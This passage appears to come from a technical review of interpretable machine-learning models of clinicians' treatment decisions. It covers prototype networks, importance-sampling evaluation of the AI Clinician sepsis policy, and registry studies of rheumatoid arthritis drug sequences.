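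The study tested this on 1,565 arthritis patients with at least two years of follow-up, over 50 random splits. An ordinary tree scored an AUROC of 92.0, and splitting the decision in two raised it to 92.8. Adding a third tree for the first treatment raised it to 94.9, compared with 91.8 for a recurrent network, and cut calibration error to 1.3 percentage points from the ordinary tree's 2.7. Splitting the decision did not help for 11,482 sepsis patients, because clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously and do not face the same choice between staying and switching. All the sepsis models also scored lower than in the four-disease comparison. The recurrent network reached 88.1, down from 95.7, probably in part because the sepsis records covered only the first 24 hours, when treatment is hardest to predict.

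*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* suggests that prototypes may work better where trees fit poorly, but did not test them. A prototype network could also separate the decision to switch from the choice of new drug, with a set of prototypes for each. Rare switches would then have their own representative cases.

Two studies from 2026 show why this division matters outside arthritis. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) recommends whole prescriptions and analyses drugs already in the patient's record separately from new ones. It also compares models that recommend the same number of drugs, so that a model cannot score better just by listing more. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, used a language model to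 predict the epilepsy drugs doctors prescribed to children at two Ugandan referral centres. The model received clinic notes and earlier prescriptions, and learned from the records of 50 patients by writing down lessons from its mistakes.

The model's most probable answer matched the doctor's exact set of drugs at 70% of visits in the first group of patients and 75% in the second, which came from a centre the model had not learned from. It matched the doctor's choice 95% of the time on the half of cases where it was most confident, though those may well include many visits at which the doctor continued the same drugs. Without the local lessons, the language model tended to choose drugs that Western doctors would prefer. Prototype models could have a similar problem, because a model can contain a great deal of medical knowledge and still describe the wrong hospital's practice.

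### What a reader can see in each model

Among the models with similar scores, some describe a whole population of patients, while others work best for explaining a single decision.

| Model | What the reader gets | Whole population | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | a set of yes-or-no questions | yes, if the tree is small | yes, by following one path |
| Logistic regression with summaries | a fixed weight for each input | yes, if there are few inputs and treatments | yes, by adding up the weights |
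| Recurrent tree | a tree that changes with the patient's history | partly | yes |
| Contextualized policy recovery | a separate set of weights for each decision | only after grouping many sets | yes |
| Prototype network | a few real patients, with treatment probabilities | yes | yes, by similarity |

Decision trees work best when a short one fits well. Matsson and colleagues consider the 30-leaf arthritis tree, with its 29 questions, hard to understand as a whole, but a clinician with one patient only has to answer the few questions along a single path. Logistic regression is best suited to tasks with two options and few variables, such as the Alzheimer's scans, where it came within three points of the recurrent network with a list of weights that fits on a page. For arthritis, 33 observations and eight treatments require 264 weights before any history is included, and few people could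 understand treatment practice from those.

POETREE is designed to show how the meaning of a measurement changes over time. For Alzheimer's disease, it gives a clinician a small decision tree based on the latest dementia rating and scan result, and the tree changes from visit to visit depending on what happened at the last one. Once a patient has severe symptoms and a shrunken hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory), the tree stops recommending scans because the diagnosis is already clear. Pace and colleagues point out that this agrees with published guidance. They also found that in 8.4% of the data, the model gave a scan a 90% probability but the doctor ordered none. Some of these cases may be oversights, but even a perfectly calibrated model should be wrong in up to one in ten of them.

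Each question in the trained tree combines all the inputs, and the developers then simplify it to use only one. Matsson and colleagues found that this simplification drastically reduced performance, so they tested the trees without it. The recurrent tree's scores in the comparison therefore come from a version that is harder to read than the one in the published diagrams. In POETREE's own tests, the model scored 0.62 on Alzheimer's scans and 0.68 on antibiotics, slightly above a recurrent network's 0.59 and 0.67.

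Contextualized policy recovery gives the most precise account of a single decision. A recurrent network turns everything up to the previous step into weights, and a logistic regression applies those weights to today's measurements:

log-odds of treatment = θₜ · xₜ, where θₜ depends on the earlier history

A clinician can read exactly how much each of today's results contributed. Deuschel and colleagues found, for instance, that high creatinine made doctors less likely to continue antibiotics, plausibly because it can signal kidney damage from the drugs. With a prototype network, a reader would have to change the creatinine value and recalculate to see its effect.

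Contextualized policy recovery also fits well. In its developers' tests, it scored 0.72 on Alzheimer's scans, the same as the recurrent network, and 0.82 on antibiotics, against the network's 0.83. In the independent comparison by Matsson and colleagues, both models scored lower on the scans, but contextualized policy recovery was still the best interpretable model. The experiments covered only yes-or-no decisions, so the method appears in only one column of the comparison. The method also doesn't show how the history produces the weights, but a second version shows the effect of every past observation and scored only two or three points lower on antibiotics.

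Contextualized policy recovery is weak as a description of a clinic because thousands of decisions produce thousands of sets of weights. The researchers had to group and plot these weights to see that previous antibiotics drove most of the differences. The best argument for prototypes over this method is that a clinician can read a summary of ten prototype patients directly. But the clinician has to accept the encoder's hidden measure of similarity.

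None of these scores measures which model people understand best. Matsson and colleagues compared how well the models fit and did not try to measure interpretability because, they say, it depends so much on domain knowledge. Pace and colleagues did ask five practising clinicians in the UK to rate how well they could understand several models of Alzheimer's scans, but the survey did not include prototypes. A plain decision tree that ignored history was rated 9.3 out of 10, though its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. POETREE was rated 8.3, and a recurrent network with a list of important features 0.3.

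## Sepsis: testing a proposed treatment policy with ten prototype patients

A model can match clinicians' decisions closely without showing whether patients would do better under different ones. In *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2022) studied this question for sepsis by evaluating the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors that a computer learned from intensive care records. They used their network's ten prototypes to examine where the AI Clinician and physicians would treat patients differently, and how much each difference affects the estimated results. The estimates come from importance sampling, the usual method of off-policy evaluation, and the prototypes serve as a check on it.

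### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling estimates how a target policy would perform from the patients who happened to receive the treatments it would have chosen. Each of them also stands in for similar patients whom clinicians treated differently. If p is the behaviour policy and π the target policy, a patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in that patient's care:

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / p(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) / p(a₂ | h₂)] × …

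For example, a patient might face two treatment decisions. Clinicians start a vasopressor in 25% of such patients at the first decision and stop it in 80% at the second. This patient started the drug and then stopped it, as the target policy would always do, so the patient's weight is (1 / 0.25) × (1 / 0.8) = 5. Clinicians would treat only 20 of 100 similar patients this way, so each of the 20 represents five people. A patient who received anything else at either decision gets a weight of zero.

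The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if clinicians followed it. With R as the outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death, the estimate for n patients is:

value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

This works because the probability of a whole course of care depends on the treatment choices and the patient's responses to them. The probability of each response to a given treatment is the same under either policy, so these probabilities cancel out of the ratio and nobody needs to model them.

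The formula can give impossible answers in small samples. If three of ten patients matched the policy above, one more than expected, and all three survived, the estimated survival rate would be 15 / 10, or 150%. The *weighted* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which gives 15 / 15, or 100%. Its estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, but it is slightly biased. The AI Clinician's developers used the weighted version and acknowledged its bias in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics.

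Both versions assume that no unmeasured confounder influenced any of the decisions. This assumption can fail in intensive care. For example, if a family chooses comfort care and nobody records the choice in a form the model can use, the patient receives no vasopressor and dies, and the death makes withholding the drug look more harmful than it is.

### Overlap and effective sample size

Overlap requires that p(a | h) is above zero wherever π(a | h) is. If clinicians never gave a treatment to some kind of patient, no weight can replace the missing outcomes. Rare treatments are also a problem, because a patient who received a treatment that clinicians choose 1% of the time gets a weight of 100 from that one decision.

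Analysts measure the damage with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. The heavily weighted patient's outcome then gets about half of the total weight in the estimate.

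Long courses of treatment make this worse. The sepsis patients described earlier had a median of 13 decisions. If clinicians agreed with a strict target policy 60% of the time at each decision, only about one in 770 such patients (0.6¹³) would match it throughout, and the rest would be given no weight.

The same problem arises in chronic disease. Matsson learned a policy for rheumatoid arthritis from half of a group of 1,565 patients and evaluated it on the other half, repeating this 50 times. On average, 779 patients were available for the evaluation, but the effective sample size was 3. Changing the policy to give every drug at least a 1% chance of being chosen raised this only to 5.

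Other estimators avoid part of the problem. Per-decision importance sampling weights each result only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in arthritis, where every visit has a measure of disease activity, but not in sepsis studies that score only survival at the end. Direct methods fit a model of how patients respond to predict results under the target policy. They don't use weights, but they must extrapolate wherever clinicians never tried the treatment. Doubly robust methods combine weighting with a response model. Matsson accepts that these alternatives can sometimes be more reliable than importance sampling.

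### Why never treating can look better than treating

Missing overlap can make a harmful policy look good. When evaluated on intensive care records, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, the main treatments for low blood pressure in sepsis, could appear to do better than the physicians.

An invented hospital with one decision per patient shows how this can happen:

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All |
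|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Survival under the physicians | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Patients who received no drugs | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 2 | – | – |

The physicians treat everyone who is severely ill but leave half of the mildly ill patients untreated, and 95% of those untreated patients also survive. Only these 300 patients match the never-treat policy, so the weighted estimate of its value is 95%, compared with the physicians' 77%. This estimate excludes the severely ill patients. The unweighted formula divides by all 1,000 patients, so it treats the 400 severely ill patients as if they had died and gives an estimate of 57%.

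The effective sample size is 300 because all 300 weights are equal, so it does not reveal the problem. The average weight is more useful. It should be about 1 over all patients when overlap holds and the probabilities are right, but here it is 0.6. This shows that about 40% of the patients are missing from the estimate, but not which ones.

The prototypes can fill that gap. One of them would be a severely ill patient with low blood pressure and failing organs. Next to the patient's record, a chart would show that the probability of no treatment is close to 0 under the physicians' practice and 1 under the target policy. A clinician could see at once that the estimate contains no information about patients like this one and that the proposed policy would be dangerous for them.

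A fitted model rarely gives a probability of exactly zero. If the network estimated that 0.2% of severely ill patients go untreated, each untreated patient among them would get a weight of 500. A few such patients could greatly raise or lower the estimate, and they may well be people for whom doctors had stopped active care.

In their reply to critics, the AI Clinician's developers denied that their policy favoured the least sick patients, but accepted that where the computer and the clinician differ, little can be inferred about which was right. How much importance sampling tells us about the AI Clinician therefore depends on where and how often it departs from the physicians.

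### Where the AI Clinician departs from physicians

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and the doses of fluid and vasopressor into the same 25 combinations that the prototype network predicts. For each state and dose combination, they counted from the records how often patients were in each of the other states four hours later. They assigned a reward to survival and a penalty to death. An algorithm then worked out which dose combination in each state led to the best expected outcome, assuming that patients would also get the best doses later.

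This kind of learning can favour rare treatments. Suppose physicians gave the usual dose 100 times in one state. Eighty patients moved to a state with 90% survival and 20 to a state with 50% survival, so the estimated survival with that dose is 82%. Physicians tried another dose only ten times, and all ten patients moved to the better state, so its estimated survival is 90% and the algorithm selects it. But if ten doses were each tried ten times and were all exactly as good as the usual one, there would be a 68% chance that at least one would have all ten patients move to the better state. Matsson notes that algorithms that learn from fixed records often overestimate the value of treatments that rarely appear in them.

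A full comparison of the AI Clinician with the physicians covers 750 states and 25 dose combinations, or 18,750 pairs of probabilities, which is too many for anyone to review directly. The prototypes reduce the comparison to ten patient histories.

Matsson's thesis describes three of the ten prototypes in enough detail to picture the patients:

- Prototype 5 has a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and a high score for organ failure, all signs of severe sepsis. This patient received aggressive treatment.
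- Prototype 7 is relatively healthy, with a slower heart rate, higher blood pressure and less organ failure, and received low doses of both drugs.
- Prototype 9 is the patient for whom the model considers every dose of fluid about equally probable.

At the first decision, every patient in the data is most similar to prototype 7 or prototype 9, so comparing the two policies at this step requires only those two prototypes' records. No patient is closest to prototype 5, perhaps because the encoder also uses earlier doses and no patient has received one yet.

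For prototype 9, the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors much more aggressively than the physicians do. An earlier thesis, *Understanding and Evaluating Policies for Sequential Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2023), concludes that some groups of patients would have received a first treatment under the policy that is rare in the records. This is a problem for the evaluation, because if physicians gave such a dose to 2% of similar patients, each of those patients would get a weight of 50 from the first decision alone. An intensive care doctor can also look at prototype 9's blood pressure and organ function and judge whether an early vasopressor would make sense. Importance sampling alone would not have revealed this disagreement, because it returns a single number for all patients.

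However, a single record can misrepresent the AI Clinician's policy. With 750 states and ten prototypes, each prototype represents patients in many states, and the AI Clinician may recommend a different treatment in each. A patient whose history is very close to prototype 9 could fall just across a state boundary and get a different recommended dose. A display should therefore show the AI Clinician's recommendations for the whole group as well as for the prototype.

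### Splitting a policy's value by prototype

A difference in treatment matters more if it changes survival. Matsson and Johansson therefore divide a policy's estimated value into a contribution from each prototype. They assign each patient to one prototype at random, with the similarity shares described earlier as the probabilities. Since every patient belongs to exactly one prototype after this step, the average outcome must be the average of the group outcomes, weighted by group size:

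value of π = Σⱼ (share of patients assigned to prototype j) × (average outcome of those patients under π)

The average outcome of each group comes from importance sampling, with each patient counting in proportion to their similarity to the prototype.

The group shares are the same for every policy at the first decision, because nobody has been treated yet, but later they depend on the policy. If a policy prevented organ failure, fewer patients would come to resemble prototype 5, so that prototype's contribution could shrink even if its patients were doing better. The formula also counts only outcomes from the chosen decision onwards. This doesn't matter for sepsis, where survival is the only outcome, but for arthritis an analyst would have to add the outcomes of earlier visits.

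In a hypothetical comparison to illustrate what the split can reveal, 60% of patients are like prototype A and the other 40% are like prototype B.

| | Share | Survival, physicians | Survival, new policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 60% | 90% | 91% | 200 |
| Prototype B | 40% | 60% | 68% | 10 |
| All patients | 100% | 78% | 81.8% | |

The new policy seems to save an extra 3.8 patients in 100, of whom 3.2 are in prototype B's group. But the evidence for that group is equivalent to only ten patients, so its survival estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, or 6 points after multiplying by the group's share. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore in the group with the weakest evidence, which the overall figure of 81.8% would not show.

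In the hospital example, the split gives a correct range for the never-treat policy, whereas the weighted estimate was wrong. The mildly ill patients contribute 0.6 × 95%, or 57 points. The other 40% of patients are severely ill, and their survival without treatment is unknown. The policy's value therefore lies between 57% and 97%, a range that includes the physicians' 77%.

Matsson and Johansson reduced the uncertainty in evaluating the AI Clinician by testing a milder policy. Matsson's workshop poster, *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation*, describes following the AI Clinician for the first decision only and the physicians afterwards, so each weight contains a single ratio instead of a long product. Under this policy, no type of patient greatly benefited from the AI Clinician's first treatment. The estimate was less certain for prototype 9 than for prototype 7, as one would expect given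 the rare doses the AI Clinician prefers for patients like prototype 9.

This is modest evidence against the AI Clinician's first recommendations. One four-hour decision may have little effect on survival, so the test could miss benefits that build up over several days. But the test cannot simply be extended to later decisions, because importance sampling is least able to assess the full policy.

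### How errors grow with the length of treatment

Importance sampling divides by the behaviour policy's probabilities, which in real records are estimates. A prototype network bases every prediction on similarities to a few patients, which lowers its accuracy on the sepsis records by about five percentage points. To see how this loss of accuracy affects the weights, the researchers needed a setting where the true probabilities were known.

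They used a simple sepsis simulator published by Michael Oberst and David Sontag in 2019. According to Matsson, the researchers first sampled transitions from the simulator to learn how its patients respond to each treatment, and calculated an optimal policy for it. They then used this policy in place of physicians to treat simulated patients for up to a chosen number of decisions. Finally, they trained prototype networks with 10 and with 100 prototypes, and an ordinary feedforward network, to estimate the policy from the simulated records.

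The measured error is |1 − (weight from the estimated probabilities / weight from the true probabilities)|. The target policy appears in both weights and cancels, so the error does not depend on which policy is being evaluated. The prototype networks produced larger errors than the ordinary network, and the errors grew as treatment went on.

Small errors in the probabilities multiply with each decision, as the differences between models did in the arthritis comparison. Errors that differ between patients don't cancel out in the weighted estimate, as a factor shared by all patients would. If the probabilities are 5% too low for healthier patients and 5% too high for sicker ones, then after 30 decisions a healthier patient counts 20 times as much as a sicker one with the same true weight. If the two groups are the same size and have survival rates of 90% and 60%, the estimate would be 89% instead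 of the correct 75%. After five decisions, it would be 79%.

Similar reasoning applies to any model of the behaviour policy, so an ordinary neural network is not necessarily a safe choice. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that poorly calibrated models could produce highly inaccurate estimates even in a simple navigation task, and that deep neural networks could be poorly calibrated on sepsis records.

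The simulator probably makes the task easier than a hospital would. Its simulated physicians all follow one policy, and its few variables contain everything that policy uses. Real clinicians differ from one another and see things the records leave out. However, the simulated courses of treatment ran to about 30 decisions, longer than most of the sepsis stays, so the largest errors would affect relatively few real patients.

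### Prototypes for diagnosis, another model for the weights

Given these results, Matsson recommended in 2023 using a small number of prototypes to compare the policies and, if needed, a more flexible model for the importance weights. The 2025 thesis likewise recommends using prototypes mainly for diagnosis and interpretation, while a more accurate model of the behaviour policy can supply the weights. It leaves open how the restriction to prototypes affects the weights and the estimated values.

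The advice is sensible because calculating weights requires more precise probabilities than expert review does. An expert who reads ten histories needs to know whether physicians often, seldom or never choose the AI Clinician's dose. Mistaking a probability of 0.30 for 0.35 would not change that judgement, but the same error repeated over 13 decisions would change a weight by a factor of 7. The random forest, which was better calibrated than either kind of network in the sepsis comparison, would be a natural candidate for calculating the weights.

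Splitting the work raises a new difficulty because the prototype network still does much of the diagnosis. It selects the ten histories, sorts patients into groups and supplies the physicians' probabilities. If the network is wrong, the diagnosis could be too.

The probabilities are the easiest part to check. A prototype is a real patient history, so any other model can make a prediction for it. If the prototype network estimated that physicians gave the AI Clinician's dose 1% of the time and the random forest estimated 10%, using the random forest's estimate would reduce the weight from that decision from 100 to 10, and much of the apparent conflict with practice would be due to the network's error. Counting how often the most similar patients in the records received that dose gives a third estimate, which needs no trained output layer but still depends on the encoder to determine which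 patients are similar.

Mistakes in the grouping are more dangerous, because they can make a bad evaluation look sound. For example, a prototype might stand for two equally large kinds of patient. Physicians always give a vasopressor to the sicker kind, of whom 60% survive, and never to the healthier kind, of whom 95% survive. The network puts both kinds in one group and assigns a treatment probability of 0.5. For a target policy that treats everyone, the overlap at this prototype looks excellent. Every treated patient gets a weight of 2, so the average weight over all patients is 1, as it should be. But all the treated patients are the sicker kind, so the estimated survival is 60%, and the records contain no evidence of how the healthier kind would do on the drug.

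Splitting the group by recorded variables, as suggested earlier for merged patients, would also reveal this mistake, because the average weight is 2 among the sicker patients and 0 among the healthier ones. An analyst should repeat the calculation with the more accurate model.

Ten prototypes can also miss a small group of patients. If the AI Clinician made an alarming recommendation for 1% of patients, and no prototype resembled them, the comparison would look reassuring. Listing the patients with the largest weights, and those with low similarity to every prototype, would help to find them.

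Both models will share any blind spot in the records, though a doctor who reads the prototype histories may notice that something is missing.

If the policies conflict at a prototype under two different models, that is therefore good evidence of a problem with the evaluation. Agreement at all ten prototypes is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound.

### Sepsis policies since the AI Clinician

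Researchers have proposed many other sepsis policies since 2018, and evaluation remains their weak point. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that differing evaluation methods make studies in this field hard to compare. They ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that random policies sometimes scored better than learned ones. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) discusses a more direct criticism, that learned policies have recommended dangerous treatment for severely ill patients. Whether sound sepsis policies can be learned from such records was still an open question.

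Matsson's 2025 results quantify the problem. They come from a separate study of only the first 24 hours of care. The study scored each policy by rewarding survival and penalising death, so higher scores are better.

| Policy | Average score | Middle half of the scores | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Q-learning with grouped patient states | 86.0 | 80.3 to 92.3 | 14.0 |
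| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random doses | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

Q-learning is a family of algorithms that learn the long-term value of each treatment in each situation. The version with grouped states is the closest to the AI Clinician. It scores much higher than the physicians, but choosing doses at random scores highest of all. The random policy scores so well because its effective sample size is less than two patients, and the patients its score depends on happened to survive. The batch-constrained and conservative versions are designed to avoid treatments that are rare in the records, but their effective sample sizes were still below 20, out of 2,297 patients.

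These figures show that the records cannot establish that the learned policies are good, as the prototypes also suggested for the AI Clinician's first treatments. The figures do not prove that the policies are bad. According to Matsson, the prevailing view in 2025 was that reinforcement learning with deep networks, which many of these policies use, is not ready for areas as risky as healthcare.

Some work looks for unsafe recommendations instead of estimating survival. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and Gordon, 2022) used the AI Clinician as a case study in safety assurance. Newer audits alter a patient's measurements and check whether the recommended dose changes in the direction sepsis guidelines call for. If blood pressure falls, for example, the vasopressor dose should not fall. These audits need no importance weights, so poor overlap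 does not affect them. Prototype patients could be useful starting points, since an auditor could lower prototype 7's blood pressure step by step and see what dose each policy recommends.

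## Registry studies: how much treatment varies and whether common practice can become advice

Sepsis treatment lasts days, but people take drugs for rheumatoid arthritis for decades, so their treatment histories have much more time to diverge. Patient registries, which follow people with a particular disease over many years, show how much variation a few prototypes would have to represent.

### From 11 first choices to 601 sequences

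Matsson, Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns in the Sequential Treatment of Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis*, used the American registry that also supplied the arthritis records for the four-disease comparison. They selected 6,015 patients who began their first biologic or targeted drug between 2012 and the end of 2021. The patients' median age was 58, and they had typically had the disease for three years. The researchers sorted therapies into 13 classes, such as a TNF inhibitor alone or a TNF inhibitor with a conventional drug like methotrexate. They counted the different sequences of classes, which they call treatment patterns.

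First therapies varied little. They could fall into only 11 of the 13 classes, and 80% of the patients who started in 2012 to 2014 received a TNF inhibitor. Each change of therapy can lead to any of the other 12 classes, so 228,096 sequences of five therapies are possible. The 1,133 patients who had at least five therapies followed 601 of these sequences, on average fewer than two patients per sequence. In a longer preprint of the study, *Patterns in the sequential treatment of rheumatoid arthritis patients starting a b/tsDMARD*, Matsson, Solomon and colleagues (2023) report that almost every sequence of six or more therapies was unique. The number of observed sequences cannot exceed the number of patients, so for long sequences the count mostly reflects the size of the registry.

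Many of these sequences are more alike than you might expect from the count. Of the 2,615 patients who had at least three therapies, 508 (19%) stopped their TNF inhibitor and later went back to one, while 361 (14%) stopped it and then started a different type of biologic or targeted drug. Of the 1,133 patients with five or more therapies, 85.3% returned to a class they had used before.

The count also depends on how the researchers define a change in therapy. They count a patient who drops methotrexate and stays on the same TNF inhibitor as having changed therapy, but not one who swaps etanercept for adalimumab, because both drugs are TNF inhibitors. The researchers chose broad classes to keep the number of patterns manageable, and they expect longer follow-up to reveal even more variation.

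Studies of other diseases suggest that small samples are only part of the explanation. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) combined 11 databases from four countries, covering 250 million patients. About 10% of the people with diabetes or depression, and almost 25% of those with high blood pressure, took a sequence of drugs that nobody else in the study took. Doctors agreed far more on the first drug for diabetes, usually metformin, than for the other two conditions. *Analysis of treatment pathways for three chronic diseases using OMOP CDM* covered the same diseases at one hospital in Nanjing and found that most patients had different pathways. A single hospital has fewer patients, so each is less likely to share a sequence with someone else.

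### What ten prototypes would keep

Ten prototypes could display at most ten of the 601 arthritis patterns, but a prototype network only has to predict the next treatment from a patient's history, not reproduce whole sequences. One or two prototypes could show that most patients start with a TNF inhibitor. Another could represent patients who are doing well and stay on their drug, and another those who restart a TNF inhibitor after a break. These regularities account for a large share of all decisions.

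The network would lose much of the detail about order. Suppose four patients start with the same drug and then try the same four other classes in different orders. The registry would count each of the 24 possible orders as a separate pattern. Matsson and colleagues suggest that researchers could group such patients if they responded similarly. An encoder might learn to treat them as similar, but a rheumatologist could not tell from the prototype whether it had.

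It would also poorly represent the patients who are hardest to treat. The researchers suspect that people who go through one drug after another account for many of the rare patterns. These patients are a minority, so they contribute little to the prediction error that training tries to reduce, and the network may assign them to a prototype with a much simpler history. Doctors most need advice about these patients, because there is little evidence about what to try after several drugs have failed. A clinic that wants to represent them could train a separate set of prototypes on patients who have had at least three therapies.

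### Why counting sequences gives an upper limit

Clinicians in a registry with 601 treatment patterns may still agree on how to treat patients. If every rheumatologist chose one type of drug when the last one stopped working and another when it caused side effects, four changes of drug, each for one of these two reasons, could produce 16 different patterns.

One way to measure the spread in treatment is the chance that two randomly picked patients followed different patterns. Suppose 50 patients with heart disease all move from a TNF inhibitor to another biologic, and 50 patients without heart disease all move to a JAK inhibitor. Two random picks from the whole group (allowing the same person twice) have a 50% chance of differing. Within each group of 50, the chance is zero. No matter how an analyst divides the patients, the average chance within the groups, weighted by size, cannot be higher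 than the chance in the whole group. Matsson therefore treats the overall spread as an upper limit on practice variation, and notes that estimating it requires no model of how clinicians decide.

The limit covers only the differences that the classes can show. If half of all rheumatologists always chose etanercept and the other half always chose adalimumab, their patients would all be in the same class. Splitting patients into ever smaller groups does not give the true figure either. With one patient per group, the variation within groups would be zero because there would be nobody to compare.

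### Differences between hospitals

Comparing hospitals gives more direct evidence, since a patient's condition should not depend on which hospital is nearest. *Association of patient- and hospital-level predictors with patterns of initial treatment* (Yang, Alveyn and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,462 newly diagnosed arthritis patients in England and Wales who started a conventional drug. Guidelines recommend methotrexate, and 71% of the patients received it, alone or in combination. After adjustment for patient characteristics, differences between hospitals accounted for 21% of the variation in who received it.

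Even a share of that size can mean large differences for patients. Models of this kind usually measure variation on the log-odds scale. If this one did, a patient with a 71% chance of receiving methotrexate at an average hospital would have an 86% chance at a hospital one standard deviation above average and a 49% chance at a hospital one standard deviation below.

Hospitals differ later in treatment too. In *Temporal and regional variation in the use of biologic and targeted synthetic*, a British cohort study, differences between hospitals accounted for about 15% of the variation in who moved on to a biologic or targeted drug. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the figure to 17%, so recorded differences between their patients do not explain why hospitals differ. Once the model included hospitals, differences between regions were close to zero, so a regional map would have hidden most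 of the variation between hospitals.

Comparing individual physicians is harder because each one has fewer patients. *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* plots the share of patients to whom each physician gave early steroids, with confidence intervals, and leaves out physicians with fewer than ten patients. Even ten patients give an imprecise estimate, since the interval for a physician who gave steroids to five of them runs from about 19% to 81%.

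Some differences also reflect outdated beliefs. Doctors used to avoid methotrexate in patients with lung disease because they suspected it scarred the lungs. Newer studies have refuted this and suggest that the drug may even delay lung damage. Yet in Yang and colleagues' data, 57% of treated patients with lung disease received methotrexate, compared with 73% of the others. The audit may not have recorded good reasons for some of these patients to avoid the drug, but the researchers conclude that the old belief persists. A prototype network trained on these records would learn that patients with lung disease have a lower probability of receiving methotrexate, and a reader could easily mistake this for sound practice.

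### Turning the most common treatment into a policy

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and three co-authors go from describing practice to proposing advice. They start with the separate decision trees for switching drugs and choosing a new one, which together give each group of patients, or leaf, a probability for each treatment. The proposed policy keeps only the k most common treatments and rescales their probabilities:

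π(a | h) = p(a | h) / Z if a is one of the k most common treatments, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the sum of the probabilities of the treatments that the policy keeps. If clinicians choose among four options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, then k = 1 gives everyone the most common option. With k = 2, the two most common options get probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The arthritis data has eight treatment classes, so k = 8 reproduces the behaviour policy.

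This design solves much of the overlap problem that makes learned policies hard to evaluate. In the example with k = 2, every patient who received either of the two most common options gets the same weight for that decision, 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. No patient gets a weight of 50 for having received a rare drug, because the policy never recommends rare drugs.

A second version also uses outcomes. Among the k most common treatments in a group, it picks the one whose patients did best on average. With k = 1 there is only one option, so the two versions are the same.

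For arthritis, the policy mostly recommends what is already common in the registry, including returning to TNF inhibitors. Patients usually start with a TNF inhibitor, and the policy recommends that the large group who seldom switch stay on their present drug. When patients on a TNF inhibitor alone or on conventional drugs do switch, they most often move to a TNF inhibitor with a conventional drug. Patients who have been taking no drug for the disease usually go to a TNF inhibitor alone.

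### What the estimates are worth

The researchers used weighted importance sampling to evaluate each policy on held-out patients and repeated this on 50 random splits of the data. The arthritis score is 10 minus the disease activity index at the next visit, averaged over visits. For sepsis, survival scores 100 and death −100. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample size | Sepsis score | Effective sample size |
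|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The effective sample sizes are the clearest success. For arthritis, the policy of choosing the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, against 3 to 7 for the policies trained with reinforcement learning. The 406 is 52% of 779, roughly what one would expect if clinicians made the most common choice 85% of the time over four decisions, the median number (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). For sepsis, the effective sample size was only 64, because patients had six decisions with 25 options each and clinicians agreed less often on the dose. Allowing three doses instead of one raised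 it to 629.

Random treatment again gets the highest sepsis score. In arthritis it also scores higher than the most common treatment, but that comparison is based on an effective sample of 1.3 patients. Ranking the policies by score alone would favor choosing drugs at random.

For sepsis, the evidence that common treatment beats current practice is weak. Current practice scores 71.6, which corresponds to 85.8% survival, and common treatment scores 74.1, which corresponds to 87.1%. With an effective sample of 64 patients, the standard error of the survival estimate is about four percentage points, three times the apparent gain. The policy with three doses is more promising, with a gain of about 1.8 points and a standard error of 1.3, but it is also closer to what doctors already do.

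The arthritis result has much stronger statistical support. The average disease activity index falls from 11.1 under current practice to 9.3 under the policy, crossing the threshold of 10 between moderate and low activity. In the middle half of the 50 splits, the score for the most common treatment lay between 0.4 and 0.8, and the clinicians' score between −1.2 and −1.0. These ranges are narrower than 95% confidence intervals, and the splits reuse the same patients, but the gap between the two scores is large compared with either range.

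More seriously, the gain could appear even if the policy helped nobody. For example, suppose 100 patients look stable in the records. Ninety stay on their drug and have an average index of 8 at the next visit. Ten switch because of side effects that nobody recorded, and their arthritis flares during the change, so their average is 20. The average for all 100 is 9.2. The estimate for a policy of keeping everyone on the same drug would come from the 90 who stayed, so its predicted average would be 8, an apparent improvement of 1.2 points. But if the other ten had stayed on the drug, their side effects might have got worse.

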